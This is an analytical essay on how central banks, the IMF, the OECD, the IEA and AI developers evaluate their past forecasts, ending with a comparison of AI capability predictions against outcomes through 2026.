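Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) argue in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* that Bernanke left some crucial problems unaddressed, and that slow reactions contributed to the Bank's errors along with unpredictable shocks. If forecasts for the next period are too low by 0.3 points, then 0.6, then 1.0, a forecaster can use those growing errors to estimate a new trend instead of waiting for inflation to return to the old one. Bernanke also worried about slow adjustment, but he recommended regular discussion rather than a statistical correction of this kind. However, Castle, Doornik and Hendry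 already knew that the trend had changed in this episode, and a forecaster using their method would also have to avoid false alarms.

### What the Bank has published since

The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 recommendations on the day Bernanke's review came out. In July 2024 it published Kanngiesser and Willems's study of its past errors. An outside evaluation in *Forecasting for monetary policy* found that the Bank's inflation forecasts had remained relatively accurate despite the large errors.

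In January 2026 the Bank published a *Forecast Evaluation Report* on its forecasts since 2015. Besides the inflation errors, the Bank reported that its forecasts of wage growth had been too high before the pandemic, while those made since mid-2021 had been nearly 3 percentage points too low two years ahead. It also found that its forecasts of growth, wages and unemployment had not made full use of the information available at the time. A rule that used only past unemployment would have forecast unemployment one year ahead with a typical error about 20% smaller than the Bank's.

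The Bank has changed some of its models in response to these errors. It improved how its main model handles energy prices. In the tools it uses to discuss policy, interest rates now affect the economy faster. Staff also have a new model for forecasting global export prices. The Bank has not yet solved the problem of wages and unemployment, which it lists as a priority for future work. It will need several years of new outturns to learn whether the changes made its forecasts more accurate.

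The report came with code and a technical paper (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026, *Learning from forecast errors*), so outsiders can repeat the calculations. A section of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* discussed the findings in February 2026, which at least brought them to the attention of the people who set interest rates.

### Letting outsiders grade old forecasts

The US Federal Reserve releases its staff's forecasts after about five years, and outsiders can then grade them without its permission. By then, an embarrassing forecast is unlikely to disrupt current policy.

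In "Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates" (2000), the economists Christina and David Romer compared the staff's inflation forecasts with those of commercial forecasters. They estimated the weights b and c in the equation

inflation = a + b × staff forecast + c × commercial forecast

Romer and Romer found that almost all the weight belonged on the staff forecast. If the commercial forecast had contained useful information that the staff forecast lacked, its weight would also have been well above zero. Somebody who had seen both could have ignored the commercial one and lost very little.

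Antonello D'Agostino and Karl Whelan found in 2008 that, between 1992 and 2001, the staff kept this advantage only in forecasting inflation, and only over very short periods. The same year, Romer and Romer compared the staff's forecasts with those of the policymakers who set interest rates. They found that the policymakers' forecasts of inflation and unemployment added almost nothing to the staff's. The Bank of England made this kind of comparison harder when it refused to produce a separate staff forecast.

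Outsiders can reach unwelcome conclusions this way, but the Fed doesn't have to respond. Changes in its models are hard to trace to these studies, and by the time a study appears, the staff may have already replaced the model. The delay also makes the method useless in a crisis. The staff forecasts from 2021, when US inflation took off, are not due out until early 2027, almost three years after Bernanke reported on the Bank of England's errors from the same period.

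### Evaluating forecasts on a schedule

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, regularly publishes evaluations of its forecasts, whether or not they have gone badly. Since 2007 it has also published a forecast of its own interest rate, so it can't blame its errors on a rate assumption taken from financial markets. After 2011 it repeatedly forecast that the rate would soon rise but kept cutting it, to below zero in 2015. Regular evaluation made this error easy to see but didn't quickly end it.

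The Riksbank had the smallest inflation forecast errors in Bernanke's table before the pandemic and the largest after mid-2021. Its evaluations may have helped in calm years, but forecasters can learn little from a record of small errors about how companies will set prices when energy costs jump.

New Zealand's central bank published reviews of its forecasts in 2002, 2006, 2009 and 2016. According to NZIER's *Assessing forecast performance* (2016), the 2016 review found that the bank had recently forecast inflation better than other forecasters, and had tended to forecast slightly lower inflation than they did. Croaking Cassandra's *How good a forecaster is the Reserve Bank?* (2016) welcomed the exercise but warned that such reviews usually cover short periods. The 2016 review covered forecasts from 2009 to 2015, only enough time for three non-overlapping two-year forecasts. If inflation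 happens to be low during such a short period, a forecaster who always predicts low inflation will look skilled. Regular reviews need to add each new period to the old record instead of starting again.

### What a commissioned review can change

A central bank that commissions its own review can give the reviewer access that outsiders would never get. Nobody could have learned from published forecasts that the Bank's staff were moving results between models by hand. A well-known reviewer can also make the bank's defense more believable. Bernanke said that other forecasters had made similar errors, and he had less to gain from saying so than the Bank did.

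But the Bank's governing body decided when to call the reviews and what they should cover. Sweden's parliament avoids this problem by commissioning outside reviews of monetary policy every few years. One of them, by Marvin Goodfriend and Mervyn King in 2016, covered the years when the Riksbank kept expecting its interest rate to rise.

A commissioned reviewer also can't make the institution follow the advice. In 2012 Stockton asked the Bank to compare forecasts with outturns more systematically. In 2015 the Bank's evaluation office asked it to learn more systematically from the past, and in 2024 Bernanke again asked for regular analysis of errors. The Bank accepted the advice every time. It plans to publish more evaluation reports, but it can still decide when they appear and which forecasts they cover.

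## A permanent evaluation office: the IMF and other international bodies

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has an office that can evaluate the IMF's work without waiting for managers to commission a review. The governments of its 190 member countries own the IMF, and some owe it money because it lends to members that struggle to pay what they owe abroad. Twice a year, the IMF publishes economic forecasts, including forecasts of growth, for almost all of its members in the *World Economic Outlook*.

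### Why a lender may want high growth forecasts

Before making a large loan, the IMF has to judge whether the country can carry its debt, and the answer depends heavily on the growth forecast. The ratio of a government's debt to GDP follows the rule

next year's ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + interest rate) / (1 + growth rate) − budget surplus before interest

where growth includes inflation and the surplus is a share of GDP. Suppose a government owes 120% of GDP, pays 4% interest and runs a surplus of 1%. If GDP grows by 4% a year, the debt falls to 115% after five years. If GDP grows by 1%, the debt rises to 134%. With the lower forecast, the IMF would have to demand deeper budget cuts, ask creditors to accept losses or find more money.

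The IMF's forecasts have tended to be optimistic for countries that borrow from it. *The IMF's Forecasting and Policy Advice Formulation Processes During the Pandemic* (Loungani, Mate and colleagues, 2023) repeats an earlier suggestion that negotiators feel pressure to agree on an outlook in which growth responds well and the debt looks sustainable.

Once the IMF and a government have agreed on such an outlook, the staff can hardly publish a different one. *An Evaluation of Commissioned Studies Assessing the Accuracy of IMF Forecasts* (Freedman, 2014) describes South American countries whose loan programs set targets for reducing high inflation. The staff kept forecasting too little inflation because a realistic figure would have contradicted the program.

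The IMF can fairly reply that a program forecast is conditional on the government keeping its promises, but readers of the *World Economic Outlook* see one column of growth figures. The economist Jon Faust, who reviewed the forecasts in 2013, suggested that the IMF label program forecasts as conditional on success, have outsiders produce them, or admit that they follow different criteria.

### Accuracy studies by outsiders

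Between 1988 and 2013, the IMF's research department obtained five studies of its forecasts, four by outside economists and one by an IMF economist. Michael Artis wrote the first after members of the Executive Board, who represent member governments, worried that the forecasts were biased. He found that forecasts for industrial countries were fairly accurate and about as good as those of the OECD, a research organization of mostly rich countries. But for developing countries without oil, assuming no change in growth would have been more accurate than the IMF's forecasts.

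The later studies also found that the IMF's forecasts were too optimistic. For industrial countries, the average forecast of next year's growth was too high by half a percentage point in 1971–91, by a third to a half of a point in 1990–2003 and by 0.4 points in 1990–2009. Allan Timmermann's 2006 study, which covered 178 countries, also found large overestimates of growth and underestimates of inflation in countries with IMF programs. But the published version, *An Evaluation of the World Economic Outlook Forecasts* (2007), concluded that the IMF performed about as well as the average of private forecasters.

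Timmermann recommended computing forecasts corrected for past bias and using them as a guide. He recognized that bias might change over time. It did in the mid-2000s, when the IMF underestimated growth in many countries for several years, so the correction would have made those forecasts worse. It would have helped again in 2009.

The IMF responded to Timmermann in a box in the *World Economic Outlook* of April 2006. It said it had begun acting on three of his recommendations, and it introduced fan charts in response to a fourth. Freedman found no public response to the three earlier studies, and none of the five studies examined whether the IMF had followed the advice of the one before. Senior officials told him the studies had helped persuade departments to update forecasts more often. One said the mere existence of the exercise helped keep people honest.

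Faust's study was still an unpublished draft when Freedman wrote. It recommended a standard system of continuous evaluation, because forecasters can't detect a recent change in an economy from a study done every several years. When IMF economists listed the earlier studies in 2021, they left Faust's out.

### The 2014 evaluation

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, set up in 2001, works independently of management and at arm's length from the Executive Board, according to the office's own *IMF Forecasts* (2014). Outsiders evaluated the office for the fourth time in 2024, according to the IMF's *Implementing Board-Endorsed Recommendations from the 2024 External Evaluation* (2024).

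For the 2014 report, the office examined growth forecasts from 1990 to 2011. It also surveyed government officials and the IMF's own country economists, and used internal personnel data to test whether experienced economists forecast better. (They did.) The Independent Evaluation Office's *The Quality of IMF Forecasts*, the chapter on accuracy, gives the median error for forecasts of the next year's growth made each spring. Here a positive number means that the forecast was too high, in percentage points:

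| Countries | All years | Recession years | Other years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.29 | +6.27 | 0.00 |
| Advanced | +0.30 | +4.14 | 0.00 |
| Emerging and developing | +0.04 | +6.50 | −0.30 |
| Low-income | +0.50 | +7.03 | +0.11 |
| With an IMF program | +0.43 | +7.03 | +0.07 |

The office concluded that the IMF had no consistent institutional bias, because the optimism in its forecasts came mostly from recessions, which private forecasters also failed to predict. That conclusion is too generous, because it separates recession years from the rest after the outcomes are known. A forecaster who allows properly for the chance of a recession should look slightly pessimistic in years without one.

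Suppose an economy grows by 3% in nine years out of ten and shrinks by 4% in the tenth. Average growth is 2.3%. Someone who always forecasts 3% is right in normal years but too optimistic by 0.7 points on average. That forecast correctly gives the most likely outcome, but a government that uses it to plan its debt will borrow too much. Faust had asked the IMF to say whether its forecasts were meant to be the most likely outcome or the average one.

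The office did explain why the staff might avoid forecasting recessions. Reviewers ask country economists to justify any forecast that differs from other forecasters', and economists can avoid this by staying close to the consensus. Predicting a recession that doesn't happen may also seem worse than missing one that does, particularly since the IMF's prediction could frighten investors and help cause a recession.

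Schwartz reported in the *Foreword* that short-term forecasts of growth and inflation were unbiased in most loan programs, but tended to be optimistic in high-profile cases with exceptionally large loans. Accuracy in most programs is weak reassurance when the loans differ so much in size. If forecasts are accurate for nine loans of $1 billion but overestimate growth by 3 points for one loan of $30 billion, the average error is 0.3 points per program but 2.3 points per dollar lent.

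Government officials didn't seem worried. Three-quarters said the IMF's growth forecasts for their own country were about right, 18% said they were consistently too low, and only 6% said they were consistently too high. Most of the officials who complained therefore thought the forecasts were too pessimistic, although the record showed more optimism than pessimism.

The office found the most room for improvement in how the IMF learned from its errors. Only half of the country economists who answered its survey said that anyone had analyzed past forecast errors while they worked on their country. About a quarter said this happened every year or after every forecasting round. Many economists also took over a country with little information from their predecessor. This makes it difficult to learn how the old forecasts were made and why they were wrong, and around 40% of the economists interviewed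 said it made forecasting harder.

### What the IMF did about it

The Independent Evaluation Office's *Recommendations* asked for regular outside studies, with a public reply to each, and a more systematic review of errors. They also covered guidance on forecasting methods, a public description of the forecasting process and publication of old forecasts. According to the IMF, the Executive Board supported all five recommendations when it discussed the report in February 2014. In the IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director* (2014), Christine Lagarde fully supported four but gave only qualified support to publishing more forecast data, which her staff thought might be costly and useful mainly to a small group of researchers.

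The IMF's *Implementation Plan in Response to the Board-Endorsed Recommendations for the IEO Evaluation* (2015) turned the recommendations into specific promises with deadlines. Internal auditors then reported on progress in the IMF's *Eighth Periodic Monitoring Report on the Status of Implementation Plans* (2017) and its successors:

| Promise | Result |
|---|---|
| Publish past forecasts and outturns | Done in April 2015, with forecasts back to 1990 |
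| Send country economists reports on past errors | Done twice a year since July 2014 |
| Release an outside study by the end of 2015 | Finished in late 2018, published in August 2021 |
| Discuss the causes of large errors in internal meetings from January 2016 | Still incomplete in June 2018 |
| Have departing economists leave notes for their successors | Fewer than 30% of those surveyed in 2015 had received one |
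| Build a model to keep medium-term forecasts consistent | Tried for three countries, then stalled |

The one recommendation that Lagarde had hesitated over, publishing a database, was among the first to be carried out. A small team can finish that task, but getting hundreds of economists to examine their errors requires their managers to keep asking. Only 15% of economists said that their performance review had covered their help with handovers. The IMF's *Ninth Periodic Monitoring Report on the Status of Implementation Plans* (2018) expected little improvement in handovers without better incentives. It also found that the heads of country teams stayed for less than two and a half years on average, so many had moved on before their longer forecasts could be graded.

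The budget may have been part of the problem. The plan assigned the equivalent of 4.5 full-time employees a year to the medium-term model and 0.35 to learning from past errors. By 2018 the research department had decided that further work on the model wasn't feasible.

In February 2020 the Executive Board reviewed 24 stalled promises from several evaluations. It kept eight of them, including those on handovers and length of stay, under monitoring so that staff could rewrite them, according to the IMF's *Tenth Periodic Monitoring Report on the Status of Management Implementation Plans* (2020). Most of the rest, which involved long-term cultural change or overlapped with other work, moved to other reviews. This shortened the list but made it harder for outsiders to see whether the IMF kept those promises. The IMF has continued to publish the follow-up reports, and the fifteenth appeared in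 2025.

Timmermann also carried out the delayed outside study, and wrote up the results with three IMF economists. Celasun, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Growth Forecasts*, found little bias in short-term forecasts for 2004 to 2017 and less optimism than before in most IMF programs. They left 2009 out of their main results because they considered it essentially unpredictable, but they also reported the main comparisons with it included. Forecasts for three to five years ahead were typically half a percentage point too high, and for a quarter of countries the bias was more than one point. For almost half of the countries, an average of past growth would have been more accurate at those horizons. Overoptimism about growth matters for lending because even a small error adds to the debt ratio every year.

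Some of the errors were also predictable. In 2006, Timmermann found that IMF economists made too little use of their own forecasts for the United States and Germany when forecasting for many other countries. The evaluation office confirmed this in 2014 and found that they also made too little use of the forecasts for China. In 2021, Celasun and colleagues still thought that some forecasts would improve if economists made better use of the outlook for major trading partners.

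The office's independence let it publish figures that embarrassed the staff, and its budget paid for surveys and internal data work that no outside critic could have done. Because the IMF publishes the follow-up reports, anyone can see that the study arrived more than five years late. But like the Bank of England's reviewers, the office can't enforce its advice. The Executive Board can, but it has many other demands to make of management.

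### Returning to old errors in the pandemic

A permanent office can also check whether an institution repeats old mistakes in the next crisis. Loungani and colleagues, working for the evaluation office, did this for the forecasts of 2020 and 2021.

In past recessions, the IMF had lowered its forecasts a little at a time. This is a sign of inefficiency, because if one cut usually leads to another, the forecaster could have made both at once. In April 2020 the IMF forecast that world output would fall by about 3%. In June it changed this to almost 5%, and in October it forecast a smaller fall than in June. The April forecast was close to the result. Loungani and colleagues welcome these changes of direction as evidence that the staff were using new information promptly. But for nine of the ten largest economies, the IMF's June forecast missed by more than the average private forecast did.

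The IMF's June forecasts didn't support outside critics' suspicion that it was too optimistic about poor countries in order to make their need for loans look small. The median forecast of 2020 growth was 0.5 percentage points too low for low-income countries and 0.9 points too low for countries that received IMF assistance that year.

The staff made a larger mistake on inflation. In January 2021 they still expected weak demand to keep it low, and like the major central banks they failed to predict the surge. Some prominent economists had warned of it by February. Loungani and colleagues suggest that the IMF was again reluctant to question what central banks believed, a weakness the office had already criticized after the 2008 crisis.

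### Budget cuts and Greece

Two of the IMF's most useful investigations of its errors came from its staff. In "Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers" (2013), Olivier Blanchard, then the IMF's chief economist, and his colleague Daniel Leigh asked whether forecasters had underestimated the damage that budget cuts would do to growth. They took the forecasts from spring 2010 for 26 European economies and estimated

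growth forecast error = a + b × planned budget tightening

Growth was the total for 2010 and 2011, and the tightening was a share of GDP. The forecasters already knew about the planned tightening. If they had judged its effect correctly, it would not have predicted their errors, and b would be zero. Blanchard and Leigh found that b was about 1.1 (−1.1 in their paper, where the error is outturn minus forecast), so the growth forecast was too high by about 1.1 percentage points for each extra 1% of GDP in planned tightening.

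They thought forecasters had assumed a multiplier of about 0.5, which would make the actual one about 1.6. A government that planned to tighten by 4% of GDP would have expected to lose 2% of output but would have lost more than 6%. Britain's fiscal forecaster faced the same kind of dispute over public spending.

The finding mattered because the IMF had supported many of the cuts. The Financial Times reported that an early version of the result lost its statistical significance without Greece and Germany. The European Commission argued that the countries making the deepest cuts were also those where investors had lost confidence and borrowing costs had soared, so the cuts might be getting blamed for damage done by the debt crisis. Blanchard and Leigh tested other explanations, including high public debt and banking crises, and still found a coefficient close to 1. The relationship was weaker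 for forecasts made in later years, and they suggested that forecasters had learned or that multipliers had fallen. The result is good evidence that the early forecasts missed something connected with the cuts, but 26 countries in one crisis are too few to establish how large the multiplier was.

Loungani and colleagues repeated the test on the 2020 forecasts and found little correlation, so this particular error may not have recurred.

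The hardest case was Greece, which received a €110 billion rescue in 2010, of which the IMF was to provide €30 billion. IMF rules require staff to review such exceptionally large loans afterward, and they published *Greece: Ex Post Evaluation of Exceptional Access under the 2010 Stand-By Arrangement* in 2013. The program had projected a 5.5% fall in Greek output between 2009 and 2012, but output fell by 17%. Unemployment reached 25% in 2012 instead of the projected 15%. The staff acknowledged "notable failures" and criticized the initial assumption of a fiscal multiplier of only 0.5, because Greece had no currency of its own to devalue. They also thought that reducing Greece's debt at the start would have been better for the country, a conclusion the European Commission rejected.

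The Greek government also carried out some of its reforms late or not at all, so the IMF could attribute part of the miss to broken conditions. But the evaluation still identified errors in the IMF's own judgment.

The Independent Evaluation Office went further in 2016, in a report on the Greek, Irish and Portuguese loans. According to the IMF's summary, the office found that the Executive Board had changed the rules for very large loans without its usual deliberation, and that staff had prepared some sensitive documents outside the regular channels. It recommended procedures to limit political intervention in the staff's technical analysis. Lagarde rejected the premise that such intervention had occurred, and the Board didn't endorse the recommendation as written. The office's independence allowed it to raise the issue publicly, but the management and Board it had evaluated decided how to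 respond.

### The OECD's explanation

The OECD's economists examined their own forecasts for 2007 to 2012 in *OECD Forecasts During and After the Financial Crisis: A Post Mortem* (2014). They had repeatedly overestimated growth, first by underestimating the slump and then by expecting too strong a recovery. In the crisis years, the errors were larger in countries that were more open to trade and had more foreign banks, which suggests that the forecasters had underestimated how quickly trouble could spread.

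Unlike Blanchard and Leigh, the OECD found little evidence that underestimating the effect of budget cuts had contributed much to its forecast errors during the recovery. It attributed the errors more to its repeated assumption that the euro area's debt crisis would ease. Growth was weaker than forecast in European countries where government borrowing costs stayed higher than the OECD had assumed.

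This explains the errors, but the OECD is still responsible for them because it chose the assumption and kept using it after it had failed. The disagreement with the IMF's economists is hard to resolve, since heavy budget cuts and high borrowing costs tended to occur in the same countries, but outsiders can at least compare the two published analyses. The OECD also said it had begun paying more attention to financial conditions and links between countries.

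### Solar projections

Outsiders have done most of the grading of solar projections by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly rich governments on energy. The main scenario in its 2010 *World Energy Outlook* projected about 180 gigawatts of solar panels worldwide in 2024. The world reached that figure around the start of 2015, as Matthieu Metayer, Christian Breyer and Hans-Josef Fell pointed out that year. In 2017 Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted the projections from successive editions against actual installations. Edition after edition had projected that annual installations would stay roughly level, but they kept climbing.

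An assumption like that soon produces large errors. If the world installs 40 gigawatts this year and installations grow by 30% a year, it will install almost 150 gigawatts five years from now. A projection that stays at 40 will by then be too low by nearly three-quarters.

The IEA defended these as scenarios that showed where existing and announced policies would lead. Governments did adopt stronger policies than the agency had assumed. But the price of solar panels also fell faster than it expected, and its assumptions about cost and how fast the industry could grow were its own technical judgments. Cheaper panels probably also led to some of the new policies. When the errors run in the same direction for more than a decade, readers need to know how much of the gap came from policy.

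The IEA could find out by rerunning an old model with the actual policies and panel prices. Because the agency had published new figures every year, Hoekstra and the other critics could show that the projections were too low. But they didn't have the model, so they couldn't rerun it.

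## Capability projections by AI developers and who has checked them

AI developers' capability projections, which state what their models will be able to do by some date or at some scale, appear in technical reports, interviews and letters to governments. The developers publish nothing like the International Energy Agency's yearly series of projections.

The easiest projections to grade come from engineers, who predict a model's score on a particular test before training it and can check the prediction when training ends. Executives' public statements often give a date but no measurable outcome, and some give neither. In January 2025, for example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of what people can. No later event could prove that statement wrong. Gizmodo's *Big Tech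 Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Altman also told Bloomberg AGI would "probably get developed" during Donald Trump's presidency. This adds a deadline of January 2029, but people could still dispute whether a given system counts as AGI.

### Predicting a score before training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early example of a developer checking its own predictions. GPT-4 was too expensive to train several times, so engineers trained much smaller models by the same method and extrapolated. They first predicted the model's final loss, which measures how badly it guesses the next piece of text. They used the formula

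L(C) = a × C^b + c

where C is the amount of computation used in training, b is negative, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of computation can remove. Suppose c is 1, and three small models have losses of 3.0, 2.6 and 2.28, each trained with ten times as much computation as the one before. The part of the loss above 1 shrinks by a fifth each time. The small models behind OpenAI's loss prediction used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's computation, so the engineers had to extrapolate over at least four more tenfold steps. In the example, that gives a loss of 1 + 1.28 × 0.8⁴, or about 1.52. OpenAI made its real prediction shortly after training began, without using any partial results, and it was very accurate.

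A loss of 1.52 doesn't indicate what a model can do. The engineers therefore also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They found that, approximately,

average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose a small model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, and each tenfold increase in computation halves −log(pass rate). The pass rate then rises to 10%, 32% and 56%. Somebody who saw only the first figure might conclude that the model couldn't do the task, but the formula shows that a model with 1,000 times as much computation will usually succeed. OpenAI's engineers extrapolated over about this distance.

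The method works only if the small models sometimes succeed, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. It is therefore least useful for abilities that small models lack completely, which may include some of the dangerous ones. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published a graph for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It said its predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems, but it gave no error figures. A trend can also reverse. On one reasoning task, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 did better, so extrapolating would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

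Outsiders also had to trust OpenAI's account. The company recorded its HumanEval predictions before training finished, but it published them together with the results and kept GPT-4's size and training computation secret. If a prediction had failed badly, OpenAI could have left it out and readers wouldn't have known.

OpenAI said it planned to record predictions for various capabilities before training future large models, and hoped other developers would do the same. It doesn't appear to have published such predictions for any later flagship model. Meta made a similar comparison in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Its engineers predicted how much probability the model would give to correct answers, then converted that probability into a test score. They extrapolated over a 10,000-fold increase in computation and slightly underestimated the flagship model's score. Meta released the model,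 so outsiders could at least repeat the tests.

Researchers have continued to improve the method. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts test accuracy directly from the training budget, without predicting the loss first. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that earlier predictions were single figures with no stated uncertainty, and gives 95% ranges instead. Nearly all of these ranges contained the actual scores of ten models the researchers had set aside. Those scores already existed, so this was a test of the method rather than a forecast. Developers also now improve their models in ways these formulas largely ignore, such as giving a model more time to work on each answer.

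### Executives' dated statements

Four statements from 2025 show how much a verdict can depend on wording:

| Statement | Due | Outcome | Verdict | Still arguable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, January: AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | End of 2025 | Coding agents spread quickly, but general assistants did not | Partly right | How many workers must use them |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, March: AI will be "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Amodei later said it was true at Anthropic and some other companies | Missed for software in general | Whose code he meant |
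| OpenAI, October: a goal of an "automated AI research intern" | September 2026 | The deadline has passed | Not gradable as worded | What an intern must be able to do |
| Anthropic, March: "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | | Not yet due | How many fields it must master |

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), on the website AI Forecast Ledger, marks the first two predictions as missed. Amodei defended his in October 2025 by saying it had come true within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. He hadn't limited the prediction to those companies in March, and most listeners would have thought he meant programmers in general. If he had specified Anthropic's own code and published the share written by AI each month, readers could have checked the result without arguing over what he meant.

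Altman's prediction is harder to grade because he wrote "may", so strictly no outcome could have proved him wrong. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) cites a September 2025 report that Anthropic's coding agent was already earning more than $500 million a year, after its usage grew more than tenfold in three months. But agents that order food or book travel attracted few users. It therefore seems fairer to grade his prediction "partly right" than "missed".

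OpenAI described its research intern as a goal, and Altman admitted that the company might not reach it. A survey at Anthropic shows how hard it would be to agree on whether OpenAI had succeeded. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic asked 18 researchers about its model Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. If colleagues who use the same model disagree this much, outsiders can hardly judge whether OpenAI has built an "intern" without a list of tasks the intern must complete.

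In a submission to the US government, Anthropic described powerful AI more specifically, as systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology and mathematics. But Amodei had said at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. That is a different standard, and its deadline might be as late as the end of 2027. A fair grader should choose between the two statements before the first deadline passes.

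Executives can also replace an old deadline with a new one. A reader's comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* recalls that in 2023 Amodei expected something that sounded a lot like AGI in two to three years, or by 2025 or 2026. By Davos, his estimate was 2026 or 2027. The Met Office's daily updates to its 15-day forecast similarly replaced its earlier predictions. A one-year delay may be a small error for a forecast like this, but readers can see it only if they have a record of both dates.

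The AI Forecast Ledger keeps such a record. By September 2026 it had settled five of its 11 forecasts and counted only one as correct. Three of the four misses came from heads of AI companies, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. These results can't show how often developers are right, because the site deliberately collects the boldest predictions, which are more likely to fail than cautious ones.

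Its fourth miss shows another way grading can go wrong. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The site marked this missed because the number of radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth is good evidence against his advice, but it doesn't show whether the software was better at reading scans. Hospitals might keep hiring radiologists for legal reasons, or because radiologists also do other work.

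### Scoring the outsiders

Outside forecasters made larger errors than company leaders over the 18 months to October 2026, and mostly in the other direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were also too slow. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. These are some of the figures:

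| Forecast | Forecaster | Predicted | Outturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers (median) | About 2054 | Solution announced in September 2026 |
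| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |

(The length of a task here is the time a skilled person would need for it.)

The most striking error is in mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers answered that survey in December 2024. Less than two years later, OpenAI announced that AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a less cautious forecast from experts, whose median was a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 6% in the first year. Todd himself had given 7% by the end of 2027, which earns a Brier score of 0.86 if the announced solution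 is correct. A single event can't show that any of these forecasters was badly calibrated, but their errors on the test scores were in the same direction.

Todd gives two explanations for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly low scores rise. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, the same amount of progress might later take it from 10% to 20%, but he tended to expect closer to 12%.

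He thinks his median forecast of $225 billion for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. Like most forecasters, he correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on output or employment.

Todd's verdict on company leaders seems to conflict with the AI Forecast Ledger because the two use different measures. The site records whether a prediction came true on time, while Todd looks at how late it was. He estimates that events the leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. A six-month prediction that came true after a year would therefore be a miss on the site but a modest error for Todd. His measure is more useful to a government that needs to know whether to prepare this year or next. But the error is modest only because the forecast period was short. If events again took up to three times as long as forecast, one expected in four years could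 take 12.

Outsiders have also been too optimistic. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey about progress during 2025. Respondents expected the best AI to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, and it scored 81%, according to AI Futures Project. But they underestimated the combined revenue of leading AI companies by about half.

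A general record of good forecasting may not help much either. In a 2022 tournament on risks to humanity, superforecasters and domain experts predicted better than the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or things that change slowly. They would presumably do worse when a trend speeds up, as AI progress did after 2024.

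### How the writers of "AI 2027" graded themselves

The most detailed self-grading in this area comes from a small forecasting group rather than a developer. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI automates programming and then AI research, and becomes far more capable than people during 2027. The group included many specific predictions so that it could check them later.

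In February 2026 the group estimated how fast the world was moving compared with its scenario. If something the scenario placed ten months ahead takes 20 months, the pace is 50%. The group put the overall pace at about 65%. Counting all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power. The group chose the lower figure because it considered computing power less informative than direct measures of ability. This made its own scenario look less accurate, so the choice doesn't seem self-serving.

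Individual results varied. The group had predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Progress in the length of programming tasks that AI could complete was at 104% of the pace in the group's original model but 66% of the pace in its published graph. The figures differ because the graph contained an error. The group reported both, so readers can distinguish the graph's error from any error in the forecast.

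Six months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. They also removed some old predictions from the calculation, including those about test scores in mid-2025. This is reasonable for estimating the current pace, but the August figure can't be directly compared with the 65%, because one of the scenario's clearest misses no longer counts. They should also have calculated the August figure with the old predictions included.

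They also acknowledged other misses. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, contrary to the scenario, which also overestimated how secure the leading American developers would be against hackers. The largest error was about how prominent AI would become in public opinion, although they suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it.

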